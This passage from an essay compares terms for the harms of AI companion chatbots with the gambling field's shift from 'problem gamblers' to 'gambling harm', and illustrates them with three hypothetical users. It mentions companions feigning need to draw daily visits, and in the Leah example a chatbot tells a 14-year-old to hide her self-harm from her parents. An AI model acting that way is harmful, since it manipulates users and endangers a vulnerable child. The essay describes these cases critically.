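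"Manipulative technique" avoids this difficulty because it describes an act, whoever it is used on. It also matches users' complaints. Agarwal and colleagues found reports of emotional manipulation across the roles that companions play. But it is unclear which techniques count as manipulative. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that seem to need a visit every day, and others that unlock new abilities for people who chat often. Feigned need is manipulative, but unlockable abilities may be no worse than a café's loyalty card.

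Names for single harms are the easiest to understand, provided that they don't include an unproven cause. "AI psychosis" implies that AI causes the psychosis, but according to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the most direct evidence comes from case reports and conceptual papers. A doctor can instead write "delusions during heavy chatbot use", which records what happened and leaves the cause open.

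### From "problem gambler" to "gambling harms"

Gambling researchers have already tried naming harms instead of a kind of person. Their surveys used to count "problem gamblers", often by asking about symptoms such as returning to win back lost money. New Zealand's Gambling Act of 2003 defined harm more broadly, as any harm or distress that a person's gambling causes or makes worse, including harm to families and workplaces.

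Langham, Thorne and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding gambling related harm*, developed this idea in Australia. They consulted 35 professionals, interviewed 25 people harmed by their own or someone else's gambling, and read 469 posts on support forums. They defined gambling harm as any consequence of gambling that reduces the health or well-being of a person, family, community or population. By this definition, a boy whose father loses the rent money on a horse has suffered harm, even if it has only happened once.

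The same research group produced a checklist of 72 harms, from reduced savings to bankruptcy, and later a 10-item version. Britain's Gambling Commission adopted a framework that sorts harms into resources, relationships and health, as *Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* describes.

Campaigners have also tried to change everyday language. The Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Quick Reference Language Guide* (2026) recommends replacing "problem gambler" and "gambling addict" with "people experiencing gambling harm", and "gambling expenditure" with "gambling losses" or "money taken". *Moving from problem gamblers to people with a gambling problem*, from Britain's Royal Society for Public Health, reports a suggestion to say "problem operators" instead.

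The change drew attention to people whom the old name left out. RSPH estimates that each gambler who suffers harm negatively affects about six other people. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that compared the well-being of different groups of gamblers. Problem gamblers accounted for 15.3% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers for 38.5% and low-risk gamblers for 46.2%.

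This can happen because there are so many low-risk gamblers. In Victoria, researchers rated health and well-being from 1 (ideal) to 0 (a life not worth living). They estimated that problem gamblers lost 0.44 each and low-risk gamblers 0.13. If a town has 10 problem gamblers and 100 low-risk gamblers, the problem gamblers lose 4.4 in total and the low-risk gamblers lose 13.

"Low-risk" is also a misleading name, because it suggests that problems lie only in the future. Browne and Rockloff (2017) point out in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling* that people in this category already have some symptoms, which may include harm.

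The new language also made it easier to criticise companies. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, argue that the industry deflects attention from its own conduct by blaming harm on people with gambling problems. They estimate that about 449 million adults have at least an occasional symptom or adverse consequence of gambling, and that 80 million of them have gambling disorder or problematic gambling.

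They still found the diagnosis useful for comparing products. They estimate that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casino or slot games, compared with 8.9% of those who bet on sports.

### Fifty sneezes

Critics think the new approach blurred the difference between a harm and an ordinary choice. Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, warned against setting the threshold for harm too low. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, looked at the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often. Six were consequences that could follow from many hobbies, such as having less money to spend or doing less exercise. Someone who buys a football season ticket, for example, also has less money for restaurants.

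In IAGR's *Understanding Gambling Harm*, an article for gambling regulators, Delfabbro compares adding up such small harms to equating "50 sneezes to 1 case of the flu". He cites a Tasmanian study in which recreational gamblers, who had no symptoms of problem gambling, averaged 0.05 out of 10 on the short harm scale, so at most one in 20 could have reported any harm. But because there were so many of them, their total harm came out higher than that of moderate-risk and problem gamblers combined.

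Defenders reply that the milder items are warning signs of worse trouble. Murray Boyle, Browne and colleagues (2021), in *Opportunity Costs or Not?*, tested three of them against a scale of indisputable harms. Browne and colleagues report that the mild items were valid indicators of severe harms such as social isolation and missing work. In another study, people who reported any of five disputed items had lower well-being and more distress. These findings are a good reason to ask gamblers about reduced savings, but they don't show that every gambler with reduced savings has been harmed.

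The results also depend on which harms researchers ask about. When a survey in New South Wales asked only about moderate and severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half of them. *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, found that lower-risk gamblers accounted for most of the harm but that problem gamblers usually experienced the most severe harm. A more recent review, *Methodological and Conceptualisation Issues in the Measurement of Gambling Harm* (2024), describes the studies that find most harm in lower-risk groups as good quality, but calls for more attention to severity.

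Researchers who count the harms of AI companions could make the same mistake by giving "watched less television" the same weight as "stopped seeing friends".

### Nadia, Tom and Leah

Suppose three people use the same AI companion:

- Nadia, 30, tells it about her day every evening. She sleeps well, sees her friends and has no wish to stop.
- Tom, 19, roleplays with it until four most mornings. He has deleted the app several times over the past year but always reinstalls it. He is exhausted and his friends have stopped calling.
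- Leah, 14, has used it for a quarter of an hour a day for one week. She mentions that she has been cutting herself, and it tells her to hide this from her parents.

| Name | Nadia | Tom | Leah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | No | Probably | No |
| Problematic use | No | Yes, but it sounds mild | Perhaps, but it hides what happened |
| Compulsive use | No | Yes | No |
| Emotional dependence | No sign of it | Only if he relies on it for comfort | No sign of it |
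| Addictive design | Possibly, but without harm to her | Yes, if its features keep him up | Irrelevant to the harm |
| Manipulative technique | No | Only if it pressures him to stay | Yes, if the secrecy helps to prolong the relationship |
| Single harm | None | Lost sleep and lost friendships | Encouraged to hide self-harm |

Nadia uses the companion heavily, but *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* notes that heavy use of conversational AI can remain purposeful and controlled. She might still score a few points on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has items on using the chatbot to relieve anxiety, losing sleep and hiding one's use. A careless list of harms could also cover her case, because she has less time for other hobbies.

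For Tom, the names of the individual harms are accurate but incomplete. Someone who knows only that he is short of sleep may advise him to go to bed earlier, which he has already tried. "Addiction" and "compulsive use" both convey that he needs help with stopping.

His case also shows a weakness in how the critics sort harms. Delfabbro and colleagues class sleep lost to time spent gambling as an ordinary trade-off, like staying up to watch television, but count sleep lost to worry as a real harm. Tom loses several hours of sleep most nights to roleplaying, and he would be just as tired if worry kept him awake instead.

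"Problematic use" is least helpful for Leah. Her parents might respond to it by reducing her time from 15 minutes to ten, when she needs them to find out that she is cutting herself. From "encouraged a child to hide self-harm," they would learn what happened, and the company would learn which kind of reply it has to prevent. Nobody would first have to decide whether the reply was a technique for keeping her attached.

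### Will anyone act on a milder word?

One objection is that mild words don't move people to act. "Addiction" frightens people, and a politician who campaigned against "problematic usage of the internet" might struggle to win support. Wardle and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from their study of new gambling legislation in 80 jurisdictions from 2018 to 2023. They found that a third cited health reasons, which were often about preventing addiction or gambling disorder rather than wider harm. Lawmakers may therefore find addiction the more persuasive reason, although they may simply know less about the other harms. But the new legislation mainly legalised online gambling, so concern about addiction did little to restrain the industry.

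The objection is strong against "problematic use" but much weaker against specific names. Most parents would be more alarmed to hear that a chatbot had told a 14-year-old to hide her self-harm than to hear that some teenagers were addicted to the chatbot.

People with serious problems may also prefer the stronger word. McGinlay, Delfabbro and King (2025), in *Self-Labelling, Causal Attributions and Perceived Stigma in People Negatively Affected by Gambling*, surveyed 300 people who had experienced substantial gambling problems:

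| Label | Accepted it as a description of themselves | Would use it to describe themselves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Addicted to gambling | 76% | 56% |
| Problem gambler | 71% | 34% |
| Person harmed by gambling | 50% | 18% |

Nearly all the participants came from a website that pays people to complete surveys, and two of the three researchers were already prominent critics of how others measure gambling harm. The differences are large, though. A helpline that advertised only to "people experiencing gambling harm" might miss callers who think of themselves as addicts, so it could use both terms.

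Using several names need not confuse the public if each name refers to a different harm. People already cope with separate names for alcohol problems such as drink-driving, alcoholism and liver disease. Several names have confused researchers, as Dagnino and colleagues found, but that confusion comes from using different names for the same thing, or one name for different things.

Finally, arguing over words can delay help. Tom doesn't care whether his doctor writes "addiction" or "compulsive use" if she can help him sleep and see his friends again. The clinic in Boston treats young people without settling the question first, and Leah's parents could act as soon as they read the chatbot's reply. But if Tom's insurer pays only for a recognised disorder, his treatment may depend on the name, and his doctor has good reason to argue for "addiction".
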